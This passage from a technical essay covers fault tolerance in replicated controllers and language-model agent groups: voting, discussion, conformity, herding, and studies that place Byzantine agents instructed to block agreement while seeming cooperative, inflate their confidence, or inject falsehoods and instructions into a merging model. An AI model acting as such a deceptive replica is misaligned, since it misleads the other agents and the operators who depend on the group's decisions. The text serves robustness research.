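The median of the three values would have stayed near 2.3°. The computers used the median for most measurements, but not for this one, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three values with the median 25 times a second as a check. Two rules dealt with a sensor that differed too much from the median:

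- If the difference lasted more than 1 second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed even briefly, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then took one new average without first checking it against the median.

On flight 72, a first spike started the 1.2-second hold but was too short to trigger the first rule. A second spike was present when the hold ended, so it went straight into the average, giving (50.6° + 2.3°) / 2, or about 26°. The computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. Airbus reproduced this movement in a simulation in which the false 26° lasted about 0.4 seconds.

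Each flight computer had two channels that calculated the same commands and compared them. The channels ran on deliberately unsynchronised clocks, so they sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. When the hold ended, the channels briefly had different values for the angle. Their commands differed for long enough to count as a fault, and the computer gave up control of the elevators although neither channel was broken. The computer that took over had the same filter, and it pitched the aircraft down a second time.

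Airbus had introduced the hold to fix another problem. According to ATSB, Airbus originally planned to use the A320's filter on the A330 and A340. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time and the computers rejected the correct sensor 1, so Airbus redesigned the filter. Its safety analysis covered spikes and steadily drifting values, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The supplier of the measuring units had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. ATSB notes that this was the only such accident in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus later redesigned the filter again. Designers of similar filters should test them on sequences of false readings as well as single ones, since no single spike could have caused this accident.

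### Approximate agreement

Replicas that start from different inputs can bring their values closer together by exchanging them. Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues described this method, called approximate agreement, in 1986. The fault-free replicas' final values must be within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of those replicas' starting values.

In each round, every replica sends its figure to the others. Each replica then sorts the four figures it holds, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the remaining two. Suppose A, B and C start at 61%, 62% and 63%, and a faulty D sends 95% to A, 62% to B and 10% to C.

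| Replica | Figures it holds | Figures it keeps | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 62, 63, 95 | 62, 63 | 62.5% |
| B | 61, 62, 62, 63 | 62, 62 | 62% |
| C | 10, 61, 62, 63 | 61, 62 | 61.5% |

The healthy replicas were 2 points apart and are now 1 point apart. D can't prevent this, because whatever it sends, each healthy replica keeps the middle healthy figure, 62%, and averages it with a figure between 61% and 63%. The result is always between 61.5% and 62.5%. Each further round at least halves the gap, so five rounds bring the replicas within 0.1 points of each other.

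The figures may never become exactly equal, but a difference of a tenth of a point doesn't matter in practice to a pump. Accepting small differences avoids the 1985 impossibility result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, so a deterministic protocol can guarantee approximate agreement even if messages take arbitrarily long. With such delays, the 1986 version needs six replicas to tolerate one fault.

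### The consistent comparison problem

Small differences can become large ones when a program compares a number with a threshold. Suppose each replica smooths its temperature readings and enters an emergency mode if the result is 90 °C or above. In that mode, it orders 100% until the operator resets it. Replicas A and B receive the same readings but add them up in a different sequence. A gets 90.0001 °C and orders 100%, while B gets 89.9999 °C and orders 75%.

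Both programs are correct, but their outputs differ by 25 points, more than any sensible tolerance would allow. The difference also persists, because A is now in emergency mode and B isn't. In the next second they apply different rules to the same reading.

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) identified this difficulty in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. It showed that nothing can guarantee that such programs will be consistent when they compare the results of finite-precision calculations. With four replicas, two may fall on each side of the threshold and leave the voter without a majority. Three replicas will produce a majority, but the voter may report a healthy replica as faulty.

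Rounding the temperatures before comparing them moves the problem to the boundaries between rounded values, such as 89.95 °C. Both replicas agree on 90.0 °C when they round to the nearest tenth of a degree. But 89.9501 °C also rounds to 90.0 °C, while 89.9499 °C rounds to 89.9 °C, so two replicas that calculate those values would still disagree.

The replicas can instead use one of the exact protocols to agree on the smoothed temperature before they compare it with the threshold. This requires every program to calculate a smoothed temperature, which limits how different the programs can be. Neural networks from separate training runs usually share no such intermediate value. Their switching points may also differ by whole degrees, so they will disagree more often than two conventional programs that differ only in rounding.

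Designers can also remove the jump. If the pump speed rises steadily from 75% at 89 °C to 100% at 91 °C, a difference of 0.0002 °C changes the output by only 0.0025 points. This works for a pump speed, but not for an action that a replica either orders or doesn't, such as opening a relief valve or deleting a storage volume.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model has a similar problem each time it adds a token (a word or part of a word) to its output. The model calculates a score for every possible token, and the serving software chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two copies of a model often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score.

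*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. The common explanation for differing outputs is therefore incomplete. According to that explanation, the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding.

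The outputs differ mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how the software divides long sums into parts, and therefore how it rounds them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that this also happens on servers without GPUs.

Suppose an agent's next token could be "restart", with a score of 14.2031, or "scale", with a score of 14.2030. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one replica may restart a server while the other adds capacity.

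Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the software divides each sum the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, built on this work. They also had to change how SGLang divides long prompts. It used to fill each chunk of work to its limit, so where it cut one prompt depended on the length of the prompt before it. In deterministic mode it cuts prompts only at fixed intervals.

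The developers tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials per test. When they sent the same prompt in batches of different sizes, the ordinary mode gave three or four different outputs. In a harder test that mixed prompts of different lengths from one long text, it gave up to 18. The deterministic mode gave a single output in every test.

Deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster of the three versions of the software that computes attention, a central part of the model's calculation. With the slowest version, it took 45% to 55% longer. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a slowdown of 61.5%.

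Users can turn on SGLang's deterministic mode with one option at startup. The mode also makes random sampling repeatable. Each request can include a seed, a number that determines the random choices, so the same prompt and seed give the same output even above temperature zero. In September 2025 the mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another widely used serving program, has also added a batch-invariant mode.

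For replicas on separate machines, identical outputs would let a voter compare commands exactly and detect a machine that corrupts its calculations. A slowdown of a third may be acceptable for an agent that takes a minute to decide. But the operator has to control the serving software, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do, and should use the same software and hardware for every replica. The prompts must also be identical, including any logs the agents have read. Exact comparison doesn't help if the designer wants the replicas to be different models, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

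### Different words, same action

Voters for language-model agents therefore often need to judge whether commands mean the same thing. Suppose a pool of four web servers is overloaded. A writes a command that sets the pool to six servers, and B writes one that adds two.

The simplest method is to make the replicas choose from a fixed set of actions, such as resizing a pool, restarting a server or doing nothing. The voter can then compare the choices exactly. But no replica can propose an action the designers left out, even if it is the right one.

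Schema extraction lets the replicas write freely, then uses a parser to turn each output into fixed fields, such as the action, the target and a number. Both commands become "resize, web pool, 6", provided the parser knows that the pool has four servers. But the original commands can still have different effects. If a network fault causes the system to carry out the command twice, A's leaves six servers and B's leaves eight.

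Embedding distance works on any text. A model converts each output into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The voter treats two outputs as equivalent if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. Lala and Harper had objected that "near" and "far" mean nothing for most of the data that computers exchange. Embeddings provide such a distance, but they also bring back the problem of choosing a tolerance. "Delete the old volume" and "Do not delete the old volume" may be close together because they share most of their words and their subject. A threshold strict enough to separate them may also separate two harmless descriptions of the same action.

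### Epistemic State Replication

He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose Epistemic State Replication, a way to replicate agents whose reasoning differs. It divides each replica's state into an evidence log and a set of beliefs. The log records what has happened, such as measurements, transactions and command results, and a conventional consensus protocol keeps it identical on every replica. The beliefs are the replica's interpretation of that evidence, including summaries, conclusions and plans, and may differ between replicas. Each belief lists the evidence and earlier beliefs that support it, so the system can later withdraw a false belief and whatever depends on it.

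When a replica proposes an action, a majority of replicas must confirm that the safety policy allows it. The system then carries out the action and adds the result to the log. The replica records its new beliefs, and a majority of replicas check that these are still compatible with their own.

Compatibility depends on which actions are admissible, meaning that the policy permits them given what a replica believes. He and Yu offer designers three possible tests:

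- The actions that two replicas select are both admissible and count as equivalent.
- The replicas agree on which safety-critical actions are admissible, whatever they think of the others.
- The difference between their sets of admissible actions is below a limit, with each action weighted by importance.

The last test depends on how well the weights are chosen. Suppose A would allow restarting a server, adding a server or clearing a cache, and B would allow restarting a server, adding a server or redirecting traffic. They differ on clearing the cache and redirecting traffic. If each of these has a weight of 0.1, the difference is 0.2, which is within a limit of 0.25. If B would also allow deleting a database, with a weight of 1, the difference is 1.2 and the replicas are incompatible.

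He and Yu also prove a limit on how far apart two replicas' beliefs will be on average. They assume that each shared update multiplies the distance by a factor γ, which is less than 1, and that errors then add no more than δ on average. If the starting distance is d₀, the average distance after t updates is at most

γᵗd₀ + δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ)

The first term shrinks towards zero, leaving δ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the long-run average distance is at most 0.1. This constrains the distance at any particular moment much less, since an average of 0.1 is compatible with a distance of 0.2 half of the time and zero the rest.

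The assumption about γ is also strong, as He and Yu acknowledge. In approximate agreement, the halving follows from arithmetic. With language models, designers would have to show that an update brings two models' beliefs closer together, which He and Yu expect only under strict rules about evidence and contradictions.

He and Yu tested a prototype in a simulated cloud system with 100 services. Two of the five replicas ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, two ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one ran Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. The system processed 12.4 decisions a second when replicas shared only their main beliefs and the supporting evidence, compared with 2.6 when they shared their full reasoning. He and Yu also gave replicas the false belief that a database had crashed. Undoing the resulting actions but not the belief led to an average of 6.4 repeat mistakes per fault. Withdrawing the belief as well reduced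 the average to 0.15.

These figures come from one recorded run, and He and Yu describe the results as illustrative. They did not keep the exact prompts, the models' temperature settings or the fault injection rate. The run shows that the parts can work together, but not how well they would work elsewhere.

### Who judges equivalence?

The design depends heavily on the component that judges whether actions are safe and beliefs compatible. He and Yu include its errors in their list of possible faults, but they report no error rate from the simulation. They suggest building it with a set of formal rules, a schema extractor, a trained classifier, embeddings with a threshold, or human review.

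Suppose the judge wrongly approves one unsafe action in 100. If five replicas have judges that err independently, an unsafe action passes only when at least three of them wrongly approve it, which happens about once in 100,000 cases. If all five use the same judge, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the rate stays near one in 100.

The prototype's cache adds to this risk. Checking for a contradiction with a language model took about 380 milliseconds, so the system stored earlier verdicts and reused them. The cache answered 92% of checks in about 4 milliseconds, which brought the average below 35 milliseconds. But if a cached verdict is wrong, the system will repeat the error every time the same pair of beliefs comes up.

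The order of the checks is another weakness. In He and Yu's pseudocode, a replica looks for a contradiction between two beliefs only if the distance between them exceeds the threshold. If the distance is computed from embeddings, "Database 3 has crashed" and "Database 3 has not crashed" may be so close that the replica skips that check. Looking for contradictions first would avoid this, but would require many more checks.

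For actions that could do permanent harm, a judge that compares fixed fields is safer than one that compares free text, because designers can list the possible actions and test how the judge treats each pair. Twenty actions form only 190 pairs, although targets and quantities add more cases. With free text, designers can test only a sample of what the replicas might write.

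## Language-model replicas that reach agreement by discussion

Unlike pump controllers, language models can settle a disagreement by reading one another's reasoning and changing their answers. A designer can have the replicas answer separately and use fixed code, an ordinary program with a rule set in advance, to count the answers. Alternatively, the designer can have the replicas discuss. Each replica then reads the others' answers and revises its own, repeating until enough answers match or time runs out.

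Discussion allows an outnumbered replica with a good argument to change the group's answer. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three models work on a number puzzle. Two answer 17 because of faulty arithmetic, while the third identifies a sequence of primes and correctly answers 13. A majority vote returns 17, but if the models read one another's working, the two that were wrong may find their mistake.

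Discussion has a drawback, because the replicas' answers are no longer independent. Suppose replicas A, B and C are each right 80% of the time. If their answers are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If B and C always adopt A's answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though every vote is unanimous.

How often must discussion correct a mistake to be worthwhile? In this example, two replicas are right and one is wrong in 38.4% of cases, and one is right and two are wrong in 9.6%. Let r be the probability that discussion turns a wrong majority into a right one, and w the probability that it turns a right majority into a wrong one. Discussion changes the share of right decisions by

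0.096r − 0.384w

so it helps only if r is more than four times w. Good replicas have less to gain from discussion than poor ones, because their majority is usually right already.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways replicas can reach a false consensus. Replicas built on the same model may share a mistake before discussion starts, and discussion does not reliably correct it. They may also start with different answers and, during discussion, drift towards whichever looks most popular.

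### The ETH Zurich experiment

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can agree on a number when no number is better than any other. Each fault-free agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent the others a number and a short justification, and kept a private note about its strategy. The agents then voted on whether to stop.

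The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. The outcome is valid if all fault-free agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

The researchers first ran 600 games with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, none of them faulty. They used two open Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. One version of the instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, and the other said that all were honest. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid agreement.

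| Games with no faulty agent | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Smaller model | 15.8% |
| Larger model | 67.4% |
| Larger model, with the warning | 59.1% |
| Larger model, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The warning made results worse even though none of the agents it described were present. Without it, the larger model also took about half as long to reach agreement.

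These are poor results for such an easy task. All the agents receive the same list of numbers, so a program that always picks the lowest one would produce valid agreement after a single exchange.

The researchers then grouped eight fault-free agents, all using the larger model, with one to four faulty ones. The faulty agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number and invent any justification, but they had to send the same message to everyone and couldn't impersonate other agents or block messages. A single faulty agent was enough to make the success rate collapse, even though these limits make the attack much weaker than a full Byzantine fault.

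The faulty agents mostly kept groups from agreeing before the rounds ran out, and rarely led them to an invalid outcome. The stopping rule probably contributed, because a group of twelve with four faulty agents needs eight votes to stop. If the faulty agents all vote to continue, all eight fault-free agents have to vote to stop.

For the cooling pump, a blocked decision is better than a wrong one, because the pump can go to full flow. But a faulty replica that blocks every decision can keep the plant out of production indefinitely.

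Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two model sizes from one family and one attack strategy. The game also has no right answer, so it measures how well models agree but not the quality of their decisions.

### Larger models and larger groups

Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in a 2026 *Science Advances* study. According to ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, each agent began with one of two meaningless options. The agents took turns seeing everyone else's current choice and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree.

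The researchers describe each model by a single number, its majority force, which measures how strongly the popular option attracts it. The same pattern appears in a physical model of a magnet, in which atoms tend to line up with one another. In the standard form of that model, if the shares of the two options differ by m, the next agent picks the more popular one with probability

½(1 + tanh(βm))

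Here β is the strength of the attraction, and the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as βm grows. If 60% of agents hold one option and 40% the other, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent joins the majority with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the group drifts back towards an even split.

In the experiment, groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed near 50:50, according to *Studi Ungkap Jawaban Agen AI Ternyata Bisa Ikut-ikutan Suara Mayoritas*, an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. ScienceAlert reports that groups could be expected to agree up to a size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

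This suggests that the weak results in Zurich may not apply to more capable models. But the *Science Advances* task was easier. It had two options and no faulty agents, and the agents didn't need to recognise that they had agreed. The models named in the two articles date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may well do better in the Zurich game, but neither experiment tested them.

### Filtering proposals in code

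In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) repeated the number game with 15 fault-free agents running a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds, and each agent saw only the proposals from the round before. Some faulty agents pushed the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

At a temperature of 0.5, the fault-free agents agreed in 7 of 10 games with no faulty agents, 1 of 10 with two and 3 of 10 with four. A suitable protocol would guarantee agreement in all of these cases, since tolerating four faults takes 13 agents and the group had 19. With six faulty agents, no game succeeded, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

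The researchers took their remedy from approximate agreement. Before a fault-free model reads the proposals, a program sorts them and removes the f highest and the f lowest. With this filter, the agents agreed in all 10 games with two faulty agents and all 10 with four. When the researchers overestimated the number of faults and removed six proposals from each end, the agents still agreed in every game with zero, two or four faulty agents. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively.

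The attackers in these games were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker that stays within the range of the fault-free proposals could evade the filter.

It is also unclear what the models contribute, since a program that can sort the proposals can also pick the middle one without any discussion. The filter would be more valuable for plans or commands, but these cannot be ranked from highest to lowest. Anand and Pappas leave such tasks to future work.

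### Weighting votes by confidence

Another remedy gives more influence to more confident replicas. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured confidence either by asking each model to state a number from 0 to 1 with its answer or by training a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

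The vote has two stages. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

The researchers tested groups of seven agents, six of which they labelled Byzantine. The tasks were school mathematics problems and a safety test of whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. When all the agents could communicate with each other, the probe raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14% to 100% on both tasks. Stated confidence raised the share from 70% to 90% in mathematics, but only from 26% to 30% on the safety test. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, stated confidence lowered the share on the safety test from 17% to 4%.

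Zheng and colleagues describe this as tolerating faults in 85.7% of the agents, far above the one-third limit in Byzantine theory. The comparison is misleading because their faulty agents were mostly weaker models that made mistakes. In the mathematics test where agents stated their confidence, 70% of the agents were right before any exchange, so most of the six "Byzantine" agents must often have been right. Each task also had only 10 questions, which the researchers chose because strong models answered them well and weak ones badly.

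A faulty replica could easily defeat the scheme by reporting falsely high confidence. Suppose A, B and C propose a pump speed of 60% with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and a faulty D proposes 10% with confidence 1. D reports the highest confidence, so A, B and C all adopt 10% in the first stage. An ordinary majority vote would have chosen 60%.

The probe is harder to manipulate, because a model can't raise the reading just by outputting a high number. But the probe needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. An attacker who controls the computer that runs D could also falsify the probe's reading.

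### Scoring answers without a leader

In some discussion schemes, one agent acts as leader and the others vote on its answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out two weaknesses. A run of faulty leaders causes repeated failed rounds, and these take a long time when each requires several slow calls to a language model. The group may also accept a leader's mediocre answer even when another agent has a better one.

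Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. Several worker agents answer the question in parallel, without seeing one another's answers.
2. A separate group of evaluator agents scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and consistent logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores through a protocol that stops a faulty one from sending different scores to different recipients.
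4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the best result.

The method combines the evaluators' sets of scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median, so a single malicious evaluator can't push the result outside the range of the honest scores. The method requires a majority of honest agents in each group and a network that delivers messages within a known time.

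Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs on difficult multiple-choice questions. Faulty workers inserted advertisements and altered numbers, while faulty evaluators gave the faulty workers full marks and honest workers zero. They report that DecentLLMs tolerated these attacks and chose better answers than systems that vote on a leader's proposal.

Some of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The workers were open models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, while the evaluators included much stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The median also doesn't protect against a wrong answer that most evaluators honestly prefer.

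### One model that merges the answers

The simplest scheme to build sends every answer to one more language model, which writes the final answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from a well-known version, Mixture-of-Agents. The prompt warns the merging model that some responses may be biased or wrong, and allows it to agree with one of them or work out a better answer from their reasoning. Merging can recover a correct answer that a vote would reject, such as the 13 in the number puzzle.

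A model that merges the replicas' answers is a single point of failure. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) describes a design in which this model is the "sole decision authority". If it turns one correct result in 20 into a wrong one, adding replicas can't bring the error rate below about 5%. Its instructions also include discarding outliers, which removes a lone correct answer along with the bad ones.

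A merging model also reads text from a faulty replica, which can contain persuasive falsehoods or even instructions to the merging model, whereas a program that compares pump speeds uses only the number. Berdoz and colleagues cite an experiment on Mixture-of-Agents by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic in which one deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of using several models.

Access to the original evidence doesn't always help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed of evidence, and a judge model reviewed their conclusions with access to the original material. The system still accepted more than half of the false rumours, as it did under a majority vote.

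### How often a model gives up a right answer

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured how strongly other agents' answers affect a model. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after others had given a wrong answer. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks, including a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer.

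On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Llama-3.2-3B, the model that Anand and Pappas used, did so in 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

The rate also depended on how the prompt labelled the participants. The researchers told models that the others belonged to their own group or a different one. The groups were, for example, AI or human, the same or another model family, or just Group Blue or Group Green. In some trials, one participant gave the correct answer.

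| Who gave the wrong answer | Nobody dissents | Correct dissenter from the model's own group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In Asch's experiments, one correct ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct dissenter from outside it made the model more likely to follow the majority. This matters for designers who mix models from different companies, hoping that one will correct the rest. Removing names and group labels from the messages is an easy precaution, and step-by-step reasoning eliminated most of the label effects.

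A rate of 13.3% matters if an action requires unanimous approval. If an agent proposes deleting a storage volume and only one replica correctly objects, that objection would disappear about once in every seven or eight discussions. The rate may be different with three other replicas instead of seven, so designers should measure it with the number they plan to use.

Discussion can still be worthwhile if it corrects enough mistakes, but the evidence is discouraging. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports that a model that sees other agents' answers is more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that unguided debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard tests than a single model working alone. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) reports more mixed results, which depend on the task and on how capable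 and varied the agents are.

Telling a team which agent is best may not help much either. UA.News' *Anthropic study flags ethical risks of AI agent teams* describes research at Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of agents did worse than their strongest member, even after the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert and the others, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones.

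### Herding

Conformity can compound when agents answer one after another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using a version of Music Lab, an experiment on how people choose songs. Large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs, either with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. When agents could see the count, small early leads grew into extreme results that depended less and less on the songs' appeal. The agents were generally far more susceptible to this than people, and less able to recover from it.

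Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found smaller group effects in models than in people. The tasks may explain the difference, since their questions had right answers that a model could work out, while a song recommendation is a matter of taste. An agent choosing between two reasonable repairs for a server may therefore be more open to influence than one doing arithmetic.

A group can even settle on something its members individually disfavour. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a game in which random pairs of agents try to pick the same word. Some populations converged on the word agents avoided when choosing alone. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which one word became almost certain to win ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. De Marzo and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates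 Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a similar effect with opinions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions. Testing one replica alone therefore can't establish what a group will do.

Testing one replica in its social setting may be more informative. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that measurements of a single agent predicted whether a post would spread through a simulated network, but only if they factored in how many other accounts the agent could see. An agent almost never shared a post when it saw that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when it saw that 20 of 100 had.

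Adding better agents may not stop a cascade once it has started. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, report from 12,804 runs that when related models dominate a group, adding sound agents can make a wrong course more stable. They say they have proved a law, but experiments on three benchmarks cannot establish one. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, however, reports that mixing different agents makes small individual biases less likely to grow into a biased consensus.

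### When fixed code should count

Fixed code should count the votes whenever designers can specify when two outputs are equivalent, as they can for pump speeds, choices from a list and commands with fixed fields. The replicas controlling the pump don't need to discuss their answers and don't have time to. Each replica should submit its answer before it can read the others, and the code should store these first answers so that later discussion can't erase the record of a disagreement.

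Discussion is most useful when the code finds no quorum and evidence outside the conversation can show which replica is right. Suppose A and B propose restarting a database, but C objects that the disk is full and the restart will fail. A program can check the disk and confirm C's objection even if A and B ignore it. Code should also decide when the discussion ends. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* proposes the Aegean protocol, which checks for a quorum while the models are still producing their answers, so the models don't have to judge whether they have agreed.

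Three matching votes after a discussion are weaker evidence than three matching first answers, because two of the replicas may have copied the third. For an action that can do permanent harm, a cautious rule is to require a quorum among the first answers and let replicas use the discussion only to withdraw approval. A faulty replica could then talk the others out of a necessary action, so the rule suits deleting a storage volume much better than opening a relief valve.

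## Replicas that make the same mistake

Replicas that never see one another's answers can still make the same mistake. Suppose replicas A, B, C and D learned to run the pump from records with no reading above 95 °C. On the first day the vessel reaches 97 °C, all four might propose running the pump at 20%. The voter would count four matching votes and slow the pump while the vessel overheats.

This is a common-mode fault. Here the common cause is the training data, but it could also be a shared thermometer, an ambiguous instruction or a software library that every replica uses. Such faults are hard to notice because a voter detects errors by comparing the replicas' outputs, and in these cases the outputs match.

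### When a tenth of the failures are shared

If three replicas fail independently, each with probability 0.01, the majority fails with a probability of about 0.0003. Now suppose that a tenth of each replica's failures come from a cause that affects all three. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.001. When it doesn't occur, each replica still fails on its own with probability 0.009. The majority then fails with probability

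0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

That is about one day in 800, compared with one in 3,400 before. Four-fifths of the risk now comes from the shared cause, and adding replicas hardly reduces that part.

| Replicas | Majority fails, no failures shared | Majority fails, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010 |

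The last column can't fall below 0.001, because extra votes make no difference on a day when every replica is wrong. Reducing the fraction of failures that are shared is more effective than adding replicas. If only a twentieth of failures are shared, a group of three replicas fails with a probability of about 0.0008, which is lower than the probability for seven replicas when a tenth are shared.

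A shared cause of failure affects a pair of replicas that compare outputs even more. If the replicas fail independently, a wrong speed passes the comparison on at most 0.0001 of days. If the shared cause makes both propose the same wrong speed, this happens on about 0.001 of days.

### What identical copies protect against

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Copies with the same weights have learned the same errors, so copying a controller protects only against faults that arise after training, such as a memory error in one replica.

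With language models, copying also protects against unlucky random sampling. Suppose a model usually writes the right command but by chance picks a wrong one in 10% of runs. The majority of three runs is then wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the model has learned something false, it will probably produce the same false answer in every run.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by a Claude Sonnet model. For each error, the researchers drew three more answers to the same question from the same model. All three supported the original mistake in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases. The wording changed from answer to answer, but the misconception often stayed the same. Seventeen errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that copies of a model can vote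 unanimously for a wrong answer.

### Programs written separately

Replicas can make the same mistake even when they are built separately. N-version programming relies on separate development to avoid shared errors, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating. The program applied 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

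Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code. They made one attempt with each of 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screen of 200 tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 made no mistakes. But on 429 of those tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

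An especially common mistake affected the two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the agents' programs found the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

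Other failures came from the specification, which allowed two ways of calculating an angle. They are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different results near a threshold when a program allows for rounding. This is another case of the consistent comparison problem.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible team of three programs, 17,296 in all, and had each team decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

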